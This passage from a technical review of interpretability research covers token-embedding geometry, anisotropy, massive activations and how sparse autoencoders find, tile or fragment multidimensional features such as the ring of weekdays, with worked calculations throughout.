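The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that data lie on or near a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested it in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, using the vectors that four language models assign to tokens before the first layer. For each token, they counted how many others lie within distance r. Near a point on a d-dimensional manifold, this count grows as r^d, so a plot of its logarithm against log r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope close to the token is evidence against a manifold.

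| Model | GPT-2 | Llemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | 32,016 | 32,016 | 50,254 |
| Tokens that fail the test | 68 | 33 | 40 | 54 |

Many of the tokens that failed were word fragments or tokens that occur only at the start of a word. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis that lets the slope fall with distance but not rise. A cooked noodle fits this hypothesis because it is three-dimensional close up and nearly one-dimensional from further away. Three of the four models also failed this test, each at a small number of tokens.

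Only about one token in a thousand failed the main test. Those failures are enough to reject the claim that the whole vocabulary forms one smooth manifold, but passing the test is uninformative, so the results don't confirm that the other tokens form one. The failures could also reflect strong curvature, because the test assumes a limit on curvature, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. They also argue that prompts containing the irregular tokens should produce unstable answers, but they did not measure any answers.

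These results are at most weak evidence against feature manifolds. The circle of months involves twelve tokens, and the theories behind it don't require the other 50,000 to lie on the same surface. The test also doesn't cover the later layers, where a model combines information from several tokens.

### The narrow cone

If activations pointed equally in all directions, the cosine similarity of two randomly chosen ones would be 0 on average. The higher the average, the more anisotropic the activations. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and close to 1 in the last layer, as if the activations all lay in a narrow cone.

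Anisotropy changes how to interpret a similarity score. If random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than a typical random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from each score.

The cone depends on very few coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) could calculate each coordinate's contribution in *All Bark and No Bite*. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, another early transformer, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%.

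One of XLNet's coordinates averages 180 in the last layer, while the others average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose two activations both have 180 in that coordinate and independent values in the other 767. Their dot product is about 180² = 32,400, and each has a squared length of about 32,400 + 767 × 0.77² ≈ 32,855. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0.99. Without the large coordinate it would be about 0.

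These "rogue dimensions" also affect which words look similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities accounted for only 23% of the variation in the old ones. Yet setting the same dimensions to zero in that layer hardly changed the model's predictions. The values of these dimensions depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or the first token in the text. A cosine score in these layers can therefore mostly reflect punctuation and position.

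*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* offers a different explanation of the cone. It argues that the activations form isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, and are isotropic once these are accounted for. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, take this to mean that the activations are already locally isotropic, so models may not need correcting. But *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) subtracted each cluster's average and found that, within clusters, BERT and RoBERTa were almost isotropic while GPT-2 was still far from it.

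*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* suggests that the conflict may come from using cosine similarity as the measure. This is plausible because subtracting a cluster's average makes its vectors add up to zero, so their dot products average about zero whatever the cluster's shape, even if it is a flat ring. An average cosine near zero in a centred cluster therefore doesn't show that its points spread out in every direction.

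### Massive activations

Rogue dimensions are unusual across many tokens, but some far more extreme values occur at only a few. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appeared only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

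The values of these massive activations hardly change with the input, and Sun and colleagues found that models need them as a kind of built-in constant. They are closely connected to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention regardless of their relevance. The attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so some token must receive attention even when no earlier token is useful. The massive activations concentrate attention on their own tokens, which in effect adds a nearly constant vector to the attention layer's output.

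*House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations in Mistral 7B occur at the first full stop, but move to the beginning if the text opens with the special start token. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single entry in the input to one MLP, the same entry for every text in a given model. When that entry is extreme enough, the MLP's output is approximately a mixture of a few columns of its weight matrix. Those columns have a few huge entries, so the output does too.

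Extreme activations can be too large for a common 16-bit number format to store. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the format's maximum of about 65,500 and became infinities.

### Distortions and corrections

Such extreme values can dominate PCA. Suppose that activations have 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1, except that one token in every 128 has the value 1,000 in one particular entry. The variance of that entry is then about 7,750, while the variances of all the others add up to 4,095. The first principal component is almost exactly that entry, and it captures 65% of the variance. A PCA plot shows a dense blob with a few points far away, and any ring inside the blob is too small to see. This problem is easier to notice than the false oscillations that PCA produces in smooth data.

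A sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations would have a similar problem, because its training minimises squared error. The extreme token has about 245 times the squared length of an ordinary one. At the start of training, when the autoencoder reconstructs almost nothing, this one token in 128 would account for about two thirds of the total error. Training would therefore mainly fit a value that barely varies and carries little information about the text.

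These effects mostly don't distort plots of weekday centroids. Researchers usually record the activation at the weekday or later in the sentence, away from the first token and the first full stop. PCA also subtracts the mean, which removes any large entry that is the same for every day. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so constant values affect it more.

The simplest correction is to leave out the tokens with massive activations. For sparse autoencoders, researchers can also rescale all activations to the same length. The extreme tokens then have nearly the same vector, so a single atom can represent them.

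Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections to activations by how well the resulting similarity scores matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, worked most consistently. Subtracting the average alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary a lot. Removing the top seven principal components helped in most layers but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing the values in each activation with their ranks also helped, though often less than standardising. After standardising, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent decline in quality had come from how similarity was measured.

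Corrections can also damage the geometry that researchers want to study. The largest principal component of GPT-2's weekday activations tracked intensity, so removing top components would have deleted a real feature. Standardising divides each coordinate by a different number, which can turn a circle into an ellipse or the reverse. Whitening, which also removes correlations between coordinates, helped produce the right angles between categories and their subcategories. If a shape appears only after such a correction, applying the same correction to shuffled data can show whether the correction created it.

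## Unsupervised searches for multidimensional features in sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues found the ring of weekdays in GPT-2 without choosing weekdays in advance. They searched a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for groups of atoms that together represent one multidimensional feature. This kind of search can find shapes that nobody thought to look for, which researchers miss when they choose a concept first and record only inputs that mention it.

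### When a feature splits

A feature is reducible if it splits into simpler ones. For a feature with two dimensions, this means that some rotation and shift gives coordinates a and b that meet one of these conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- The values divide into two groups that never occur together, and b is always 0 in one of them.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information is the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other, so a high index means, despite the name, that the feature does not separate. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of values that fits into a narrow band around a straight line, or the highest possible value of

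P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ),

where f is the feature's value, and v and c determine the line. With ε = 0.1, a value is inside the band if its distance from the line is less than a tenth of the typical (root mean square) distance.

We can work out both indices for the seven weekdays, assuming that they are equally common and lie at the corners of a regular heptagon. Along the axis through Monday, they have only four different values, because the other six days form three pairs with equal values. Along the other axis, every day has its own value. The second coordinate therefore identifies the day, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the first:

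(1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 × (2/7) log₂ (7/2) = 1.95 bits.

No other rotation gives a lower value. The mixture index is 2/7, or about 29%, because a line can pass through two of the seven days, but the band around it is too narrow to include a third.

In a Gaussian cloud, some rotation always makes the coordinates independent, so the separability index is 0. The band that contains the most points passes through the centre and holds 8% of them. A one-hot code gives each value its own direction, as a network might do for breeds of dog. The points for three breeds form a triangle, and a line along one side contains two of them.

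| | Separability index S | Mixture index M | S × (1 − M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays in a ring | 1.95 bits | 29% | 1.39 |
| Gaussian cloud | 0 bits | 8% | 0 |
| One-hot code for three breeds | 0.92 bits | 67% | 0.31 |

Engels and colleagues ranked candidates by the product in the last column, which correctly puts the ring first. But the strict definition would exclude the weekdays, because the line through any two of them contains none of the other five. Four equally common seasons at the corners of a square would score 0, because after a suitable rotation their two coordinates are independent coin flips. The indices therefore measure a degree of reducibility, and they suit rings with many values better than rings with few.

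### From atoms to rings

Two atoms can span the plane of a ring, but both must then be active for almost every point on it, and sparse autoencoder training penalises activity. If more atoms are available, the autoencoder should spread them around the ring so that each point needs only a few. Engels and colleagues observed this when they trained an autoencoder with ten atoms on points from a circle. Neighbouring atoms on a ring have similar directions, so cosine similarity can reveal the group.

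They first tested this on artificial data containing two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Nearly all the active atoms lay in one plane or the other, and clustering them recovered both circles.

For GPT-2, they took an existing autoencoder for layer 7 with about 25,000 atoms and divided the atoms into 1,000 clusters. They then ran text through the autoencoder and rebuilt each activation using only the atoms in one cluster, ignoring inputs that activated none of them. This removes most of the information unrelated to the candidate feature. They applied PCA to the rebuilt activations, computed both indices in the plane of each pair of neighbouring components (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5), and averaged each index over the four planes.

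They also looked at plots of about 500 clusters and found rings for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by score out of 1,000. Three clusters picked at random would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, so the indices agree with what people see in the plots. The exact ranks mean less because they depend on how the two indices are combined. With another method, the months fell to 105th, while the days and years ranked 8th and 12th.

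Engels and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for Mistral 7B, with 65,536 atoms each. They linked each atom in layer 8 to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters and again found rings of days and months. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Each word refers to both of its neighbours, so its position doesn't show that the ring represents continuous time.

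### A cone and few other shapes

The rings appeared most clearly in the second and third principal components, because the first tracked intensity. To see how this produces a cone, suppose that the atoms in a cluster share a component of size h and otherwise point around a circle of radius r. A day at angle θ, active with strength s, is then at

s × (h, r cos θ, r sin θ).

If s varies a lot, the first component mostly measures s, and the ring's radius grows with s. The method contributes to this shape because an autoencoder's strengths are never negative, so scaling them all up moves a rebuilt activation straight away from the origin. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue from tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL that the weekdays are better described as seven separate rays than as a continuous surface.

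Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other examples. Most multidimensional features might have more than two dimensions, in which case flat plots would miss them. People might also have failed to recognise some high-scoring clusters, the clustering method might be too weak, or there might be few such features to find.

Some evidence suggests that the clustering is the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that atoms covering different stretches of one manifold need not have similar directions, and proposes grouping atoms by when they are active instead. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that an autoencoder could use dozens of atoms on one common manifold and miss rarer features.

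*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered the same two models' dictionaries again and divided the number of atoms in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of their variance. The median ratio was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. Atoms with equal pairwise angles and no other structure would give a ratio of 1.25 to 1.5. Many clusters therefore seem to have fewer dimensions than their size suggests, though Mistral's median is only slightly above that range, and a low-dimensional cluster isn't necessarily a ring.

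### Mendel's argument

In June 2024 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, which argues that such structure is probably everywhere. Under the superposition hypothesis, it doesn't matter which feature gets which direction as long as the interference between features stays small.

Mendel proposes a test of this account. Suppose you have a list of all the features in a model and a perfect description of when each is active, and you assign the features random directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. The new space represents the same features, but Tuesday is no longer between Monday and Wednesday. If the model relies on that order, the description leaves out something important. Mendel stresses that the surprising result is the order of the days, not just that their directions are similar.

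He gives two further pieces of evidence. Two-dimensional maps of a dictionary's atoms show rich structure, although they should look random if the atoms' positions carried no information. When researchers train a larger autoencoder, a broad atom often splits into several narrower ones pointing in similar directions. He also suspects a streetlight effect, in which researchers find the structures that are easiest to see. Rings fit in a flat plot, and researchers already knew them from small networks trained on modular addition.

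One could keep the superposition account by adding a table of the correlation between each pair of features. Mendel is unsure whether he would count such a table as something he understands. For GPT-2's 25,000 atoms, the table would contain about 312 million numbers, while the dictionary it is meant to explain contains only 19 million.

The search that prompted Mendel's view that structure is everywhere is also the clearest evidence against it, because only two of about 2,000 clusters in Mistral looked clearly interesting. But people judged those clusters from two-dimensional plots, so this result is also subject to the streetlight effect, and they may have missed structure that such plots don't show.

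### Structure at three scales

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure in whole autoencoder dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. They computed the differences between pairs of atoms and grouped similar ones, but at first found mostly noise.

They then examined the model's own activations in layer 0, rather than the atoms, using word pairs with known relations. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, for example, should form a parallelogram, or at least a trapezoid. The raw activations formed neither shape. The differences between paired words varied most along a direction corresponding to word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words.

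Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation between relations relative to the variation within them. The parallelograms became much clearer. However, this method uses the relation labels, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it can also separate arbitrary groups. Ruling this out requires testing on new word pairs or comparing with shuffled labels. The result is also weak evidence of parallelograms among the atoms because it was obtained from activations.

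At the middle scale, they asked whether atoms active in the same passages also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of the 16,000 atoms in layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. Their best measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two atoms are each active in 10 of 100 blocks and share 8 of them, phi is 0.78. If they share only one, the number expected by chance, phi is 0.

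They grouped the atoms by phi alone, without using their directions. With two groups, one corresponded roughly to code and mathematics and the other to ordinary English. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for longer texts such as scientific papers.

These "lobes" were also compact regions of the space. Li and colleagues grouped the atoms a second time by cosine similarity, and the two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations better than they did with shuffled labels. A simple classifier also predicted an atom's lobe from its direction 74 standard deviations better than from random directions. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relation is, because with so many atoms even a weak one would be many standard deviations from chance. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because word embeddings had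 long shown that things that occur together have similar vectors.

At the largest scale, the cloud of atoms is much longer in some directions than in others. In a round Gaussian cloud, the variances along the principal components would be nearly equal. In layer 12, the variance along the kth component fell roughly as k^(−0.47), so the 100th was about 11% of the first. In layers 0 and 24, the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25, so the 100th was about a third of the first. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but acknowledge that they have not explained why any of this structure forms.

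### Explanations for the structure

Prieto and colleagues reply most directly to Mendel. They keep superposition but drop the assumption that features are uncorrelated, and their small network then arranges the months in a ring. It also groups related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms. These groups were distinct when the network represented 10,000 words in 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they reappeared when training penalised large weights. Different structures disappeared at different sizes as the network grew, with the months becoming perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals were still in order.

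This is close to what Mendel called supplementing superposition. It also shortens the giant table, because a simple rule, such as correlation that falls with distance in the calendar, can replace most of its entries. Mendel was right that nearly perpendicular directions alone don't predict the order of the days, but the statistics of text do, so that case doesn't seem to need a new theory of representation. The same explanation doesn't cover value-coded features, such as the coordinates of cities.

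*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-atom autoencoders had a match in every larger one. In some hierarchies, a broad feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned in a still larger one. Splitting may therefore partly reflect the size of the dictionary. This weakens one of Mendel's examples, though dictionary size doesn't explain the order of the days.

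### What a search adds to a plot

The search used no labels to choose the plane, so the order of the days is much better evidence than a ring found by fitting a circular probe to the centroids of seven chosen weekdays, where the labels help to produce the ring. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven items can go around a circle in 360 different orders, and twelve items in about 20 million. Inspecting a few thousand plots could conceivably turn up one ring of days in the correct order by chance, but not a ring of months. When Engels and colleagues projected activations from a separate set of weekday arithmetic problems onto the plane that the search found in Mistral, those activations also formed a circle.

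The dictionary itself is less dependable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders trained from 96 random starting points. Many atoms differed between runs, but these unstable atoms spanned largely the same subspace. This is encouraging for a method that looks for subspaces instead of single atoms. However, the shared subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's dimension, so the result doesn't guarantee that any particular plane will appear in every run.

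These searches can't show that a model uses the features they find. An autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, and both indices depend only on the distribution of the reconstructed activations. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on use, in which a subspace counts as a feature if replacing its contents with those from another prompt changes the model's answer to match that prompt. They rejected it because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which an unsupervised search is meant to avoid. They tested use separately by intervening on the circular representations of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

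Levinson's search for belief states in Gemma 2 9B shows how hard it is to test whether a model uses a feature without knowing beforehand what the feature represents. He clustered 16,384 atoms by the subspaces they span and found 13 clusters whose activations seemed to form a triangle or tetrahedron. As a control, he grouped atoms at random, and three of these groups passed the same screening. He then tested whether a token's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single atom did. Five of the 13 real clusters passed at least one of two versions of the test, and none of the random groups did. But with only three random groups, all three would fail about 30% of the time even if real clusters were no more likely to pass than random ones.

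Steering was less conclusive. Levinson pushed activations towards a corner of each shape and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The real clusters scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the random ones between 0.15 and 0.36. The highest-scoring cluster seemed to represent grammatical person and had also passed one version of the prediction test. Even for this cluster, the judge could not reliably recognise one of the three corners in unaltered text. Interventions on weekdays can give a much clearer result, because a researcher knows exactly how the answer should change when an activation moves from Monday to Tuesday.

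## How sparse autoencoders fragment manifolds, and designs meant to recover them

A sparse autoencoder usually spreads a ring over many atoms, each covering one stretch of it. This is called tiling. A single atom then reveals little about the shape, so Engels and colleagues had to search for groups of atoms. Since 2025, several research teams have designed alternatives meant to keep each shape together.

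### Why a ring attracts many atoms

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder often combines the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty proportional to the total strength of the active atoms. Other designs limit the number of active atoms instead. Both rules can favour many atoms over a few.

Consider a ring of radius 1 around the origin. Two perpendicular directions span its plane, but strengths can't be negative, so the obvious solution also needs their opposites, which makes four atoms. These rebuild the point at 45 degrees as 0.71 × right + 0.71 × up, with a total strength of 1.41. A fifth atom pointing at 45 degrees could rebuild it alone with a strength of 1. If the autoencoder has N evenly spaced atoms and rebuilds each point exactly from the nearest two, the average total strength is

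tan(π/N) / (π/N).

If only one atom can be active at a time, the largest error is sin(π/N).

| Atoms on the ring | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total strength, two active | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Largest error, one active | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Going from four atoms to eight lowers the L1 penalty by 17%, but going from 12 to 24 lowers it by less than 2%. When only one atom can be active at a time, adding atoms keeps helping for longer. Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 atoms, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. When two can be active, four atoms in total are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

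Dalili and Mahdavi, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature varies in d dimensions and at most k atoms can be active, with k less than d, the number of atoms needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k).

For the ring with one active atom, this is 1/ε, as in the example. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the number of active atoms from 64 to 32 in an experiment on artificial data, the number of atoms that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional feature's reconstruction rose from about 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, it stayed near eight.

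Sparse autoencoders may assign fewer atoms to real features than these calculations suggest. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1-penalised autoencoders on points from a circle and found that dozens of atoms each lowered the loss slightly. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about two atoms per dimension.

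The reason is probably the encoder. An atom switches on when the activation's component along one direction exceeds a fixed threshold. On a thin ring, a high threshold selects a narrow arc. When vectors vary in length, the longer ones exceed the same threshold over a much wider arc. The weekdays in GPT-2 vary in intensity, so they may be closer to this second case.

### Whether manifolds could use up the dictionary

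Michaud and colleagues worked out when common manifolds would crowd rarer features out of a growing dictionary. In their model, the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), and giving a feature n atoms reduces its loss to n^(−β). The autoencoder divides its N atoms among the features to minimise the total loss.

If β is larger than α, extra atoms on the same manifold soon stop helping, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found three million features.

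Nobody knows α or β for a real model. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause problems. When intensity varied, however, the loss levelled off early and the problem disappeared.

They also searched autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B for crowded atoms, which should have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction, and found few. In some of the autoencoders, 10 to 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. If 26 or more atoms evenly tiled a ring, the similarity between neighbours would exceed that threshold, so heavy tiling of simple rings seems to be rare in these autoencoders. The check could miss higher-dimensional manifolds, which have room for many atoms that aren't close together.

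### Capture, shattering and dilution

To define what it means for an autoencoder to find a manifold, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire) treats an activation as a sum of points on a few different manifolds, much as in the multidimensional superposition hypothesis. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace, which has two dimensions for a circle, three for a helix and four for the paper's version of a torus.

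They distinguish three ways in which atoms can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of atoms, no more than the subspace has dimensions, rebuilds every point.
- **Shattering:** different atoms are active on different stretches, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** several atoms are active at each point and the sets overlap, but no small group covers the whole manifold.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

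Bhalla and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, k of the dictionary's atoms span exactly that subspace, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error is small. The autoencoder then captures the manifold if the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for a circle (k = 2) and 0.2 for a helix (k = 3), so atoms must be more than about 71 degrees apart for a circle and 78 degrees apart for a helix.

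This theorem has little bearing on ordinary autoencoders because it assumes an ideal procedure for choosing atoms, which also allows negative strengths. Without negative strengths, rebuilding a circle around the origin takes at least three atoms in its plane, and some pair of them must have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. The condition therefore fails for the circle, the simplest curved manifold.

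Bhalla and colleagues tested the three regimes on artificial data with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, made up of six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices. Every data point was the sum of points on four manifolds. They trained autoencoders with 512 atoms, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once, then measured how well a few atoms could rebuild each manifold's contribution.

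Capture peaked at about four active atoms and got worse on either side. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of atoms shared each manifold, and with many more, redundant atoms were active at every point. Capture can't be complete even at the peak, because the eight types of manifold need 2.6 dimensions on average, so a sum of four manifolds needs about ten active atoms. The statistical links between atoms matched the true manifolds most cleanly at 8 to 16 active atoms, which is closer to this estimate.

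### Years and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained and compared five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The standard design has an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero. TopK keeps the k strongest atoms for each token, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token, and Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms.

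For concepts such as colour, temperature, age and year, they picked the most useful atoms one at a time and measured how much of the manifold each set could reconstruct. Accuracy kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. The published curve averages over manifolds and designs, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular concept.

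Individual atoms had smooth tuning curves like those of neurons. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, one atom on the temperature curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another, at the opposite end, has a label about extreme heat. Among the atoms for years, some carried information about the decade and others responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years. A last-digit atom could be local on a helix that turns once per decade, though it isn't local on a timeline.

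### Grouping atoms by when they are active

Clustering by cosine similarity can miss atoms that belong together, because two atoms that capture a circle can be perpendicular, and atoms on opposite sides of a tiled ring have a cosine of −1. To group atoms by their activity instead, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If sᵢ is 1 when atom i is active and −1 when it isn't, the probability of a pattern of activity is

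p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The number hᵢ reflects how often atom i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between atoms i and j, with the others held fixed.

An ordinary correlation mixes direct and indirect links. Suppose that atom B has a coupling of 1 with both A and C, A and C have no coupling, and every h is zero. A and C still have a correlation of 0.58, entirely through B, while the model correctly gives them a coupling of zero.

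Captured manifolds produce positive couplings because their atoms are active together. When a manifold is shattered, one atom's activity rules out the others', so the couplings are negative. Diluted manifolds produce a mixture. The method therefore groups atoms by coupling strength, regardless of sign, then uses PCA to check that each group has only a few dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues compared similarity measures using the top three atoms for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. The three concepts were separated most clearly by Ising couplings and by a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test used only nine atoms, and it gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

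When applied to a whole dictionary for Llama, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a manifold nobody had looked for, representing uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the degree of measurement error. Bhalla and colleagues still describe grouping atoms after training as a workaround, because atoms that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

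### The shape that each design assumes

An atom can stand for one concept only if the region where it is active matches the region the concept occupies. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these regions for common designs. In the standard and JumpReLU designs, an atom is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can stand for a concept only if that concept is linearly separable from the rest. TopK compares atoms with each other, which allows more flexible regions but assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also gives every input the same number of active atoms, as if all concepts had the same dimension.

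They tested the last assumption on five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used more atoms for higher-dimensional clusters. In a two-dimensional test, the best atoms of the standard and JumpReLU designs identified a linearly separable cluster perfectly, but their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster surrounded by others.

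Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, which replaces directions with landmarks, which are points in activation space. An atom's strength depends on how close its landmark is to the activation, and the strengths add up to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies mixtures of factor analysers to language models. These mixtures also divide the space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions. A curve then becomes a series of short, nearly straight pieces, so a researcher can tell which piece an activation lies on and where along it.

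Landmarks and regions work less well when an activation is a sum. If it contains a weekday and a month, a landmark close to it represents a combination, such as Monday in January. Covering every combination takes 7 × 12 = 84 landmarks, whereas separate dictionaries would need 7 + 12 = 19. Bhalla and colleagues prove that landmarks covering the sums can't also lie close to the separate manifolds, unless the other manifold's contribution can be almost zero. Hindupur and colleagues had avoided this problem by studying only concepts that exclude each other.

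The results in Llama fit this objection. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance and the mixture model about 55%, compared with about 85% or more for the ordinary autoencoders.

### Subtracting and multiplying

An ordinary encoder computes the strengths of all its atoms at once. Matching pursuit, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds into an autoencoder, chooses atoms one at a time. It picks the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just used. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so the method can find features that no linear function of the original activation can recover. The probe that decoded onion codes by removing one token at a time used the same idea.

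In a test with 20 artificial concepts arranged in a hierarchy, this design was the only one of four to recover both the levels and the relations within each level, as long as related concepts did not overlap too much. It also reconstructed activations from four vision models better than the others did with the same number of active atoms. Each extra step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, a guarantee that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces to the original matching pursuit algorithm of 1993. TopK can get worse if researchers change k after training.

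These tests cover hierarchies and reconstruction, not rings. Matching pursuit resembles the ideal procedure in the capture theorem, but the theorem restricts overlap across the whole dictionary. Costa and colleagues found that the atoms in matching pursuit's dictionaries overlap more than those in ordinary ones, although the atoms it selects together overlap less, so the theorem gives no guarantee here. Each atom is still a single direction, so someone has to group the atoms afterwards.

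Bilinear autoencoders use products. Each unit in Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, takes two linear readings of the activation and multiplies them:

(l · x)(r · x).

If u and v are perpendicular directions in the plane of a ring, then (u · x)² + (v · x)² is the squared distance from the centre, which is the same for every day of the week. The sum of these two squares can therefore detect that a day is present without identifying which one. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in x instead of x itself. One drawback is that x and −x have the same products, so if x contained only a ring of months, January would look the same as July.

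In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained bilinear autoencoders with different geometric assumptions. Their dictionaries differed but covered the same subspace of the input. This agreement is some evidence that the subspace is right, but it doesn't show which units within it are the right ones. The team also applied the method to Qwen 3.5, a family of open language models.

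### Blocks of atoms

A more direct solution is to put atoms into blocks and apply the sparsity rule to whole blocks. If a block's coordinates are z₁, z₂ and so on, which can be negative, its strength is

√(z₁² + z₂² + …).

On a ring, this strength is the same at every angle, so one block can represent the whole ring and adding more would not help.

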